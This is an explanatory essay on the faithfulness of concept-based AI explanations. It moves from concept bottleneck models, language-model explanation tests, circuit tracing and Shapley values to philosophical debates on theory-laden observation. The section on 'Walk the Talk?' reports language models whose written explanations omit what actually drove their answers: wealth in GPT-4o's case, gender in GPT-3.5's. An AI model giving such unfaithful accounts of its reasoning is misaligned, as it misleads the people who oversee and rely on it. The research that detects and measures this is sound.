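*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces f-CBM, a model trained to reduce both concept errors and leakage. Among other tasks, it classifies news articles from their text and a photograph. Its training objective penalises task leakage by squaring each concept's term in the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues, so it also penalises a concept score that carries too little information. The inference layer learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results, which makes it more flexible than a layer with a single weight per pair. The extractor is then less likely to leak information that a weighted sum could not use.

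The table compares f-CBM with three other designs, all using the larger of two CLIP networks. CT-CBM selects concepts it can detect well and uses a side channel only during training. Concept error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted concepts and their labels.

| | News: accuracy (%) | News: concept error | News: leakage | Birds: accuracy (%) | Birds: concept error | Birds: leakage |
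|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 97.9 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 72.3 | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.3 | 1.723 | 0.271 | 76.7 | 1.528 | 0.086 |
| CT-CBM | 98.5 | 0.125 | 0.281 | 77.8 | 0.201 | 0.065 |
| f-CBM | 98.2 | 0.057 | 0.004 | 85.3 | 0.273 | 0.045 |

On the news articles, f-CBM had by far the least leakage and lost almost no accuracy. On 15 species from CUB, it was the most accurate, but the independent CBM had less leakage and much smaller concept errors. In a separate test on the news articles, the curves halved the concept error and cut task leakage by 30%, and the penalty cut leakage by 73%. f-CBM was also the only design that kept improving as the experimenters corrected more concepts, while CT-CBM got worse.

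These results depend on what counts as a true concept value. For the news articles, a language model generated the list of 195 concepts, and no person labelled them. The "true" value is the photograph's similarity to the concept's name, computed by CLIP, plus the text's similarity, computed by a second model. Because the extractor is also built on CLIP, it can learn CLIP's mistakes with no measured concept error. For example, if CLIP wrongly scores photographs of dancers as similar to "athletic performance", the extractor can do the same, and a "correction" would reintroduce the mistake.

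The leakage score has the same problem. A similarity is a continuous number, so it can carry extra information about the label, as the score for a perched tanager did. If the similarity to "athletic performance" is slightly higher for music articles than for food articles, that difference counts as part of the true concept. A model that copies the difference gets a leakage score of zero, and the squared penalty discourages removing it.

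### A language model that writes the test questions

To test whether an explanation that a language model gives in words is faithful, the tester has to find the concepts in the question and change them one at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses an auxiliary language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times.

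A concept's causal effect is how much the distribution of answers changes when the concept changes. Its implied effect is the share of explanations that cite it as a reason, again according to GPT-4o. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answers. Each dataset had only 30 questions, so a statistical model pools information across the questions.

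The table gives the scores with 90% intervals. The social questions invite stereotypes, and the medical ones come from licensing exams. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Tested model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

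The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual cases are informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth. Yet changing their tasks had almost no effect on the answer (0.03), while changing their wealth had a large one (0.64). When the question didn't mention wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

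In a sample of 50 questions from each dataset that GPT-4o rewrote as the auxiliary model, 6% of the social questions and 10% of the medical ones were faulty. One edit meant to remove a patient's gender deleted "man" but left "he". Another removed an ultrasound finding from a question that still asked about "this adnexal mass". With samples this small, the true error rates could be as high as about 17% and 22%. In two of the 15 questions checked from each dataset, some of the listed concepts, such as a patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit, could not change separately.

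Even after a well-made edit removes a concept, a model may be able to infer it from the rest of the text. In a question about a patient with anorexia, every explanation from all three models cited the eating disorder, yet removing it had an effect of at most 0.04. The edited question still described a patient who refused meals and called herself fat, so the models could probably infer the diagnosis, and the method may have marked a faithful explanation as unfaithful. Replacing a concept with another value avoids some of this problem, but Matton and colleagues only removed concepts from the medical questions because they could not easily judge the effect of changing a clinical value.

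The check on GPT-4o's list of concepts covered whether each one was in the question, but not whether the list was complete, since a question can be divided into concepts in many ways. If GPT-4o overlooks a detail that affects the answer, that detail is neither edited in the question nor looked for in the explanations. When GPT-4o is also the model under test, it may overlook the same detail in both roles.

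### The remainder that a feature dictionary leaves out

Researchers who study the inside of language models use dictionaries of learned features as their extractor. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features, and a transcoder uses such features to reproduce what a layer computes, both with some error.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced one type of layer throughout an 18-layer language model with a transcoder. The resulting model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded those where the original was most confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers added back what the transcoder missed. If a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder's features account for 8, an error node supplies the other 2. The output then matches the original exactly, and a graph shows how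 much each feature and error node contributed.

The exact match is not evidence for the features, because it would still hold if they contributed 0 and the error node contributed 10. Error nodes also have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot show what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues note that the corrected model may use different mechanisms from the original. They tested this by perturbing features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

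Two scores measure how much the error nodes contribute. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to output that travels along paths without any error node. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four transcoders scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, so about 38% of the influence from prompt to output passed through at least one error node. Losses compound along a path, so if each step loses 10%, 59% is left after five steps.

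*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar gap in earlier work with sparse autoencoders. The circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

Error nodes can show when a dictionary no longer fits the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a language model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, while the scores hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. A standard CBM has nothing comparable to error nodes. But error nodes measure only what the features fail to reconstruct, so giving a feature the wrong name doesn't affect them.

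*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses such graphs to test another kind of explanation, a model's written reasoning, by checking whether it matches the model's computation. It defines the graphs with nodes only for inputs, features and outputs, so the comparison would leave out any computation the features don't capture.

### When a test and an explanation make the same mistake

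A test that uses an extractor can share the errors of the explanation it tests. This happens, for example, if a vision-language model that mistakes shaded red wings for black ones supplies both the training labels and the check.

How much this matters depends on how many errors the extractor and the check share. Suppose each is wrong about the wings of 10% of birds. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 1% of birds and both are right for 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time. If they share half their errors, that rises to 5.6%. If they share all of them, it is 10%, the same as the extractor's error rate without the check.

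Repeating a test does not reveal errors that every run shares. Li and colleagues borrow two standards from psychological testing, reliability (getting the same result again) and validity (measuring the right thing). One of their faithfulness measures was not reliable. But even reliable results can be wrong, since a model that always mistakes shade for black is reliable but not valid. Agreement between different measures is better evidence of validity, though all of Li and colleagues' measures change the activations using the same concept direction, so an error in that direction would affect them all.

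The tests in this section have different weaknesses. A rebuilding test needs no edits, so it can't produce unrealistic inputs, while a test that edits the input needs no access to the activations. When two tests conflict, at least one must be wrong or they must be measuring different things. For example, a deletion test suggested that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, but under SURF this held only when both used few concepts. The energy-based model of robot pictures had almost no leakage, but rounding its concepts still changed its accuracy.

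Some tests barely use an extractor, so extractor errors are very unlikely to explain their results. Matton and colleagues wrote a question by hand about a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 answers, and still did so in 70% after they swapped the genders and changed nothing else. None of the explanations cited gender. GPT-4o read the explanations, but the researchers checked 20 of its readings and found no mistakes.

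The reply works where the errors differ, but it is hard to establish that they do. Many image tests rely on CLIP or a similar network, and these networks may well make errors on the same pictures. Human annotators can also mistake a shaded red wing for a black one. If every test starts from the same list of concepts, none of them will cover a concept missing from it.

A developer can find out what a test detects by trying it on a known fault, as Kumar and Ahuja did with random explanations. For example, the developer could train a model to have the oak-leaf fault, which repainting the wing would reveal but a rebuilding test would not.

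## The debate on whether observation depends on theory

Scientists can also end up testing a theory with observations that depend on its assumptions. If astronomers' belief that the sun circles the earth affects what they report seeing at dawn, their reports are poor evidence for that belief. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when it depends on what the observer already believes.

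In the early twentieth century, the logical empiricists hoped to base science on reports that anyone could check. Carl Hempel's examples included a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial and a Geiger counter clicking. Most philosophers of science have since given up looking for a universal language for such reports, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009). Critics of the idea of pure observation have made at least three claims, and an argument against one may not affect the others.

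### Seeing, describing and noticing

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson argues that theory shapes what people see. He imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes the earth stands still, and Kepler believes it moves. The same image forms in both men's eyes, but Hanson holds that in an important sense they see different things. Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Thomas Kuhn made a similar claim in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), partly on the basis of psychology experiments. In one, people saw playing cards for a fraction of a second, and a few had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. Most people confidently reported an ordinary card, such as the four of spades.

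Another claim is that theory gives observation words their meaning. In Pierre Duhem's example, from *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), a visitor to a laboratory watches a physicist connect wires and follow a spot of light along a ruler, then asks what he is doing. The physicist answers that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor has seen everything that happened, but needs to learn some physics to understand the answer. The answer also relies on a theory that links the spot of light to the resistance, so it could be false even if everyone agrees where the light fell.

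Theory also affects what people think is worth noting. Kuhn points out that European astronomers started to record changes in the heavens, such as new stars, only in the half-century after Copernicus, although they needed no new instruments to see them. They had believed that the heavens never change. Chinese astronomers, whose cosmology allowed such changes, had recorded new stars much earlier.

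### Fodor's argument from a stubborn illusion

Jerry Fodor defended neutral observation mainly against the claim about seeing. The argument of Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, has five steps.

1. Perception involves inference. Countless arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image on the retina, so the visual system needs assumptions about the world to choose between them.
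2. This makes what people see depend on their theories only if the visual system can use those theories as assumptions.
3. It often ignores even relevant knowledge. People who know that an illusion is an illusion still see it.
4. The visual system therefore probably works from a small, fixed stock of assumptions and has no access to most of what the person believes.
5. If so, people who disagree about a theory outside that stock can still see the same things, and can agree on whether the theory's predictions came true.

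The evidence for the third step is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in different arrowheads. The first line has ordinary arrowheads, and the second has reversed ones, whose fins spread out beyond the line. The second line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. In Fodor's explanation, the visual system treats the fins as the edges of a corner. Ordinary arrowheads suggest a corner that juts towards the viewer, and reversed ones suggest a corner that recedes. If two lines make equally long images on the retina, the more distant one must be longer, so the visual system makes the line in the receding corner look longer.

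Fodor describes perceptual systems as modules that are encapsulated, meaning cut off from the person's other beliefs. Language comprehension may also be encapsulated. A listener has to know the language to recognise a noun, because nouns have no sound in common. But if a philosophy lecturer suddenly mentions Piglet and Pooh, the audience can make out the sentence even though they didn't expect it.

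On this view, only appearances are neutral, because people use everything they know when they decide what to believe. For example, nobody who has measured the lines believes that one is longer. The illusion also shows that appearances can be inaccurate, but Fodor needs them only to be independent of the theories in dispute, so that scientists can see a prediction fail even when they favour it. He thinks this independence helps explain why scientists agree as much as they do, even though the same data are always compatible with many theories.

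### Assumptions that everyone shares

In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), Paul Churchland replied that Fodor's conclusion would not follow even if perception were encapsulated. He argued that an observation is neutral only if its truth does not depend on any general assumption about the world. If everyone's visual system made the same assumptions, people would agree but could all be wrong, which he calls "a universal dogmatism".

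Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, accepts that perception is biased in this way. But he argues that the built-in assumptions concern things like how solid objects project flat images, and that hardly any scientific dispute depends on those. He adds that people can discover their own biases through observations that the biases don't affect, such as measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler.

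Churchland uses "neutral" to mean free of assumptions, while Fodor uses it to mean free of the assumptions in dispute. Observation that is neutral in Fodor's sense is enough to settle a disagreement, since two physicists with rival theories can both read a dial, but it does not provide a foundation that is beyond doubt. Fodor goes too far when he says that such observation might give us a "theory-neutral foundation for knowledge", unless he means a foundation that could turn out to be wrong.

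### Whether practice can change what people see

Churchland also doubts that perception is encapsulated. He says nobody ever claimed that a new belief immediately changes how things look, because learning to see differently takes practice. In his most striking example, people in an experiment wore lenses that turned the visual world upside down. They were badly disoriented at first, but after about a week the world reportedly no longer looked inverted. When they took the lenses off, they were briefly disoriented again.

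Fodor answers that people must constantly readjust the link between sight and movement as their bodies grow, so their ability to adapt to the lenses is not surprising. In a related experiment, adaptation depended on moving about actively, and subjects who were only wheeled around adapted little. This suggests that the change is in the coordination of eye and hand. To make his case, Churchland would need an example of someone whose vision changed through learning physics.

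Churchland's closest example is musical training. Trained listeners recognise chords and hear structure in a piece that others miss. He suggests that people could learn to hear frequencies in the same way, and then use them to judge speed. If a passing car's hum drops from 262 to 220 cycles per second, the car is moving at about 9% of the speed of sound, or 65 miles per hour. Fodor replies that Churchland has not shown that training changes what listeners hear, rather than how they label it. Even if their hearing does change, the cause may be long hours of listening rather than the theory of music.

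*Is perception informationally encapsulated?* (2001) agrees with Churchland that higher levels of thought influence observation, but argues that perception still contains a substantial amount of theory-neutral information. Experiments could help settle how much. In *Theory-ladenness*, Votsis (2018) discusses tests that would make people with different theoretical backgrounds rely on bare observation as far as possible, to find out whether their judgments converge.

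### Societies that barely see the illusion

Researchers had already tested the Müller-Lyer illusion across cultures, though neither philosopher mentioned this. McCauley and Henrich (2006) brought the results into the debate in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*. In a 1966 study of 17 societies, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured how much longer the line with ordinary arrowheads had to be before people judged the two lines equal. The figure was 19% for adults in Evanston, Illinois, and 1% for adult San hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari. Suku children in Congo showed no illusion.

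This may be because people who grow up among rectangular rooms and furniture learn to treat such angles as signs of depth. Whatever the cause, it seems to act mostly in childhood, since children aged five to eleven showed nearly the same pattern of scores as adults. Children were more susceptible than adults in nine of the twelve societies with data on both, although Fodor had said they are less susceptible because they have seen fewer corners.

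These results weaken Fodor's claim that the assumptions behind the illusion are built in and the same for everyone. But they don't show that people's theories affect what they see, or that adults can retrain themselves. McCauley and Henrich compare the illusion to the sounds of a language, which also depend on upbringing and are hard to relearn. Japanese speakers, for example, often cannot hear the difference between the English "r" and "l". Two scientists who grew up in different places might therefore see the lines differently, but this would not make either of them favour their own theory.

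The results may also be unreliable. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. Other animals experience it, and so do people born blind who later gain sight. It also occurs by touch and with figures that contain no straight lines. The cross-cultural evidence is also inconsistent. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest peoples in India, the Urális and Sholagas, experienced the illusion more strongly than the English did, although the theory about rectangular rooms predicts the opposite.

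If Amir and Firestone are right, Fodor's favourite example again supports the view that the visual system is built-in and universal. But then Churchland's first objection applies in full, because a bias everyone shares is harder to notice than one that varies from place to place.

### Whether observation words need a theory

Churchland considers the meaning of observation reports more important than how things look. Only a judgment, not a sensation, can contradict a theory, and a judgment uses concepts. He imagines a community that learns from childhood that heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a kettle, they think "this has a high caloric pressure" rather than "this is hot".

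People in this community also know that if they hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Knowing the cause does not dispel the illusion. A philosopher in the community could copy Fodor's argument and conclude that judgments of caloric pressure are theory-neutral, although caloric does not exist.

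Fodor replies that a theory of heat changes how people describe the feeling, but not the feeling itself. He also denies that every description changes with the theory. People who disagree about whether caloric exists could still agree that a dial points to 7 or that a liquid has turned pink.

Churchland argues more generally that even these descriptions depend on theory. If "hot" had no connection to other beliefs, such as that hot things burn or that they cool down, nothing would follow from calling something hot. A word therefore has meaning only within a network of beliefs, any of which could be false. Fodor objects that a word can appear in many beliefs without getting its meaning from them. "White", for example, may get its meaning from its causal connection with white things.

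Scientists can test a theory of heat even though philosophers have not agreed on a theory of meaning. Even if Churchland is right that the meaning of "boiling" depends on a network of beliefs, a believer in caloric and someone who thinks heat is motion share most of those beliefs, so they can agree that a pot is boiling and argue about why. They would have a serious problem only if every useful description contained a belief that one of them rejected.

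### Depending on a different theory

Scientists mostly observe with instruments, and an instrument's reading is evidence only if some theory about the instrument is true. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature relies on claims about how thermometers work, whether or not she has ever thought about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers no longer see this reliance as a fault. If the claims are true, they do no harm, and no one could interpret the reading without them.

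If observation depends on theory, a theory might be used to justify the evidence for it. Peter Kosso writes in *Observation* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this can be avoided as long as the observation does not depend on the theory being tested. He adds that theory-laden observation does not guarantee that a theory will pass its tests, since observations have often counted against the theories that scientists were testing.

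A microscope is a simple case, which Roush (2004), in *Testability and the Unity of Science*, uses to explain the condition. A biologist who studies cells relies on the theory of lenses. If *L* says that the microscope is reliable and *C* is a hypothesis about cells, then

P(*L* | *C*) = P(*L*).

Learning that the hypothesis is true would not change how likely the microscope is to be reliable. The biologist's opinion about cells therefore gives her no reason to trust some images and reject others.

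A calculation shows what can go wrong without this independence. Suppose one hypothesis is that every cell of some type contains a certain structure, and the rival is that none does. The microscope shows the structure in 90% of cells that have it and, by mistake, in 10% of those that don't. The biologist starts with even odds. Each image that shows the structure multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 9, and each image that doesn't divides them by 9. If the hypothesis is false, 20 images will typically include two that show the structure and 18 that don't. The odds against the hypothesis are then 9¹⁶ to 1, or almost two million billion to one.

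Suppose she instead uses the hypothesis to judge when the microscope is working. She accepts the two favourable images and dismisses the other 18 as faulty. The odds become 81 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis, and more images would only increase her confidence. If she judged the microscope independently of the hypothesis, she would reach the right answer despite the same mistakes in the images.

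### Where independence fails

Some theories have consequences for the methods used to test them. Suppose a psychoanalyst tells a patient that he resents his father, and the patient denies it. If, according to the theory, people resist painful truths, the analyst has a reason to discount the denial. Roush argues in *Testability and Candor* that this feature distinguishes the theories that Karl Popper criticised for being shielded from refutation, such as psychoanalysis and Marxism.

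A complete theory of physics would apply to every instrument, so any observation used to test the theory would also rely on it. Kosso's approach is to divide such a theory into the part that supports the observation and the part that the observation tests, and to ask whether one could be true if the other were false. But physicists want a theory whose parts all follow from a single set of laws, and those parts would be very hard to separate. Ian Hacking concluded that science can test its theories only because it is not unified.

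Roush disagrees, because a theory can apply to an instrument without being anyone's reason for trusting it. Hacking's own example helps to show this. A technician draws a grid with labelled squares, shrinks it photographically until it is too small to see, and makes the tiny grid in metal. If a microscope then shows the same grid and labels, even someone with no view about the ultimate laws of physics has good reason to trust the microscope.

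An observation can be independent of the theory it tests and still be inaccurate. A scratched microscope lens can put the same false line in every image, whatever the hypothesis about cells. A second microscope of a different design would probably reveal the scratch, though not a fault that both instruments share. Independence also does not help with what nobody thinks to record. European astronomers before Copernicus could have had perfectly reliable instruments and still not looked for new stars.

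### Thermometers without a known temperature

Sometimes scientists have no independent instrument. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes how this problem arose with thermometers. Nobody can see a temperature, so people infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a rule that connects heights to temperatures. To test the rule, they would already have to know the temperatures, which would require another thermometer.

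The usual rule was to mark the liquid's height in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and to divide the distance between them into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26, so at most one of them could be right.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which thermometer fluid measured temperature most accurately. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and the mercury thermometer came closest to that reading. But the calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whatever its starting temperature. Some supporters of the caloric theory rejected this assumption, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

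Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist working in the 1840s, tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He assumed only that a body has a single temperature at any one time. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading for the same body, whatever their other differences. Regnault therefore varied details that should not affect the readings and compared the results.

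Mercury thermometers failed this test. Regnault made them from different kinds of glass and set them to agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but at around 350 degrees they differed by several degrees, because the glass expands as well as the mercury and each kind of glass expands differently. Air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of trapped air, did much better. Regnault filled them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed close together over a wide range, so he chose air for his later work.

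The test avoids the circle because it never uses a true temperature. It is also neutral in Fodor's sense, since people who disagreed about the nature of heat could all accept that a body has one temperature at a time. But the test can only rule thermometers out. If air at every density expanded slightly too much in the middle of the scale, air thermometers might all read 51 at a true temperature of 50 and still agree perfectly. Regnault knew this and did not claim that air thermometers gave the true temperature.

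Later in the century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat engines. He and James Joule then found that an air thermometer needs only small corrections to match this definition. Their experiments relied on ordinary thermometers, so they used imperfect measurements to improve a theory and then used the theory to correct the measurements. Chang calls this epistemic iteration and traces it back to the sense of touch. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with what felt hot or cold. Once they trusted them, they could put one in the lukewarm water and find that the water had a single temperature, even though it felt different to each hand.

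## Whether an explanation can be independent of its vocabulary

A thermometer can correct what the two hands feel, but it cannot show that temperature is the right thing to measure. Similarly, someone can check a bird's wing and find that an extractor wrongly scored it as black, but only after deciding to describe birds by wing colour.

Calling an explanation independent of its vocabulary might mean that it uses no vocabulary at all, that it gives the same answer in every vocabulary adequate for the task, or that people can check it with evidence that does not rely on the extractor. An explanation can pass such a check even if it would differ in another vocabulary.

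### Explaining without concepts

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find the same three parts in four well-known philosophical accounts of explanation: something to explain, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. To explain why a steel ball moved across a table, for example, one can cite the fact that someone brought a magnet near it and the law that magnetic fields attract metals such as steel. Both are statements that need terms such as "magnet".

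Some philosophers avoid this dependence on vocabulary by treating explanations as things in the world. On their view, the magnet and its field are the explanation, whether or not anyone describes them. Erasmus and colleagues object that every neural network would then have an explanation just by existing, which isn't what people want when they ask for one.

A developer could instead hand over the whole network, including every weight and activation. This would reproduce each output exactly without mentioning wings or crests, but weights and activations are also a vocabulary, one that a birder can't read. A saliency map marks pixels without naming what they show, so a user who concludes from it that the model relied on the wing has supplied the concept "wing".

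### The same birds in two vocabularies

A hypothetical collection has equal numbers of two bird species. Species 1 has black wings, and species 2 has red wings. In each species, half the birds have black tails and half have red tails. A model detects two concepts perfectly, "black wing" (A) and "black tail" (B), and outputs species 1 whenever the wing is black.

Another developer describes the same birds by whether the tail is black and whether the bird is two-tone, meaning its wing and tail differ in colour. In logical notation, "two-tone" is A xor B, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

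| Black wing | Black tail | Two-tone | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 |
| no | no | no | 2 |

Anyone who knows the tail colour and whether the bird is two-tone can work out the wing colour, so both vocabularies are complete. We can also suppose that neither extractor makes mistakes.

A common way to divide credit among concepts is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It reveals the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. For two concepts, the general formula in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* by Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) reduces to

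credit of A = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(A, B) − *v*(B)],

where *v* is the value of knowing the concepts in brackets. Let *v* be the number of bits they reveal about the species. The wing alone reveals one bit, the tail alone reveals none, and the two together reveal one. The wing's credit is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and the tail's is 0.

In the other vocabulary, neither concept alone gives any information about the species, because the two-tone birds and the black-tailed birds are each split evenly between the species. Together they give one bit, so each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The tail now has half the credit, although the birds and their labels are the same and there are no perception errors.

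The statistics give no reason to prefer either vocabulary, since the two concepts in each pair are independent and each is true of half the birds. However, a weighted sum can identify every bird from its wing and tail, but at most 75% of them from "two-tone" and "black tail". A developer who insists on a linear inference layer therefore rules out some complete vocabularies.

### Renaming, regrouping and merging

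Some changes of vocabulary leave each feature's credit the same. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that Shapley values don't change when each variable is recoded separately and reversibly, for example by replacing "black wing" with "red wing". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a concept as a link between a symbol and a set of examples, so translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" preserves the concept because both words apply to the same things. "Two-tone" isn't a translation of "black wing" or "black tail", because it applies to a different set of birds from either.

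Adding a redundant concept also changes the result. If the model listed both "black wing" and "red wing", each would get half of the wing's credit. In a similar example from *Shapley Sets* (2023), the relative importance of two features depends on whether a copy of one of them counts as a third feature.

Even with a fixed vocabulary, a Shapley value depends on how *v* fills in the concepts that are still unknown. It can do this at random or use what the known concepts suggest about them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods can give very different answers when features are correlated, so a Shapley value reported without its *v* is "an underdetermined quantity". The choice of method cannot explain the result for the birds, because the concepts there are independent and both methods agree.

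The effect also occurs in practice. Hwang and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. When they grouped ages into 12 equal intervals, without changing the model, age fell to fifth. Merging White and Black people into one category, or White and Asian people, could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing, so a company could choose categories that hide discrimination.

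Unlike the bird example, grouping discards information, and it can also change what the model receives. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) proves that, for a common way of estimating Shapley values, grouping ages is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a slightly different age. Patel also tested a similar income model. For 45 to 94% of people whose predicted class stayed the same, grouping changed age's credit more than almost all reruns with a different random seed did. But the order of the features hardly changed, so the top three reasons would usually have been the same.

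### Counting errors in two vocabularies

In 1974 the philosopher David Miller used a similar recoding to argue against measuring how close a false theory is to the truth by counting its errors. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the actual weather is hot, rainy and windy. Two invented words give another way to describe it. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

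| Theory | Errors | The same theory in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The theory with the fewest errors in one vocabulary has the most in the other. The new words combine two conditions, but that doesn't make them more complicated, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" the same way, as "either both hot and Minnesotan or neither".

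Concept accuracy also counts errors, so it has the same problem. Suppose one extractor misjudges the heat on 10% of days and makes no other errors. Another always gets the heat right but misjudges the rain on 10% of days and, independently, the wind on 10%.

| | Misjudges heat | Misjudges rain and wind |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy: hot, rainy, windy | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Concept accuracy: hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 90.0% | 93.3% |
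| Days with all three concepts right | 90% | 81% |

The extractor that misjudges the heat is more accurate than the other in ordinary words but less accurate in the new words. The last row is the same in both vocabularies because translating an error-free description introduces no errors. Developers who want a figure that doesn't depend on how they divided up the concepts can report the share of inputs for which the extractor gets every concept right.

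Nobody would use "Minnesotan" as a concept, but ordinary choices of concepts have a milder version of the same effect. On CUB, mistaking a black wing for a brown one counts as two errors, but it would count as one if "wing colour" were a single concept. The number of corrections a user has to make also depends on the vocabulary. Someone who learns that it is hot after all has to change one concept in the ordinary vocabulary but all three in the new one.

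### Whether some vocabularies are more natural

An obvious reply to Miller is that heat, rain and wind are real features of the weather and "Minnesotan" is not. Philosophers who accept this reply say that some concepts "carve reality at the joints", an image that goes back to Plato. David Lewis gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, in Lewis's view, the members of any collection share a property, even if it is only that of belonging to the collection. A scarlet tanager and the Eiffel Tower therefore share a property that nothing else has. To distinguish properties like this from the ones that matter for similarity and laws of nature, Lewis called the latter natural.

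The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* compares "green" with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Green is more natural than grue, and on David Lewis's view it would be even if no intelligent life had existed. Lewis leaves it mainly to physics to find the perfectly natural properties, and he counts other properties as more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of those.

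This is hard to apply to birds. The definitions of "black wing" and "two-tone" in terms of particles would both be enormously, perhaps infinitely, long, and nobody could compare them. The weather example raises a similar difficulty. If we learn only that it is rainy, then "not hot, rainy, windy" seems a better theory than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because it has one error fewer. But the first theory could still have more errors when both are stated in Miller's new words, so we would first need to know which words to use when counting errors. Evidence about causes might help us decide.

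In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Shamik Dasgupta asks why anyone should prefer natural properties even if they exist. As Sider (2022) presents the problem in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, one could list rival properties like grue, call them "shmatural", and define a kind of value that belongs to theories that use them. Saying that natural properties are valuable because they are natural would then be no better than saying that shmatural ones have this other value because they are shmatural. Dasgupta suggests going back to Goodman's view that people impose their categories on a world that has none of its own.

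Sider defends natural properties with a stricter account of objectivity, on which a statement is objective if its truth doesn't depend on which of several equally useful meanings people give its words. Whether a cocktail made with apple liqueur is a martini is not an objective question, because people could easily have used "martini" a little more narrowly and the word would have been just as useful. The same test is useful for concept labels. Two annotators who call the same belly red and rufous may disagree only about words, but an extractor that scores a bright red wing as black is wrong on any reasonable use of "black".

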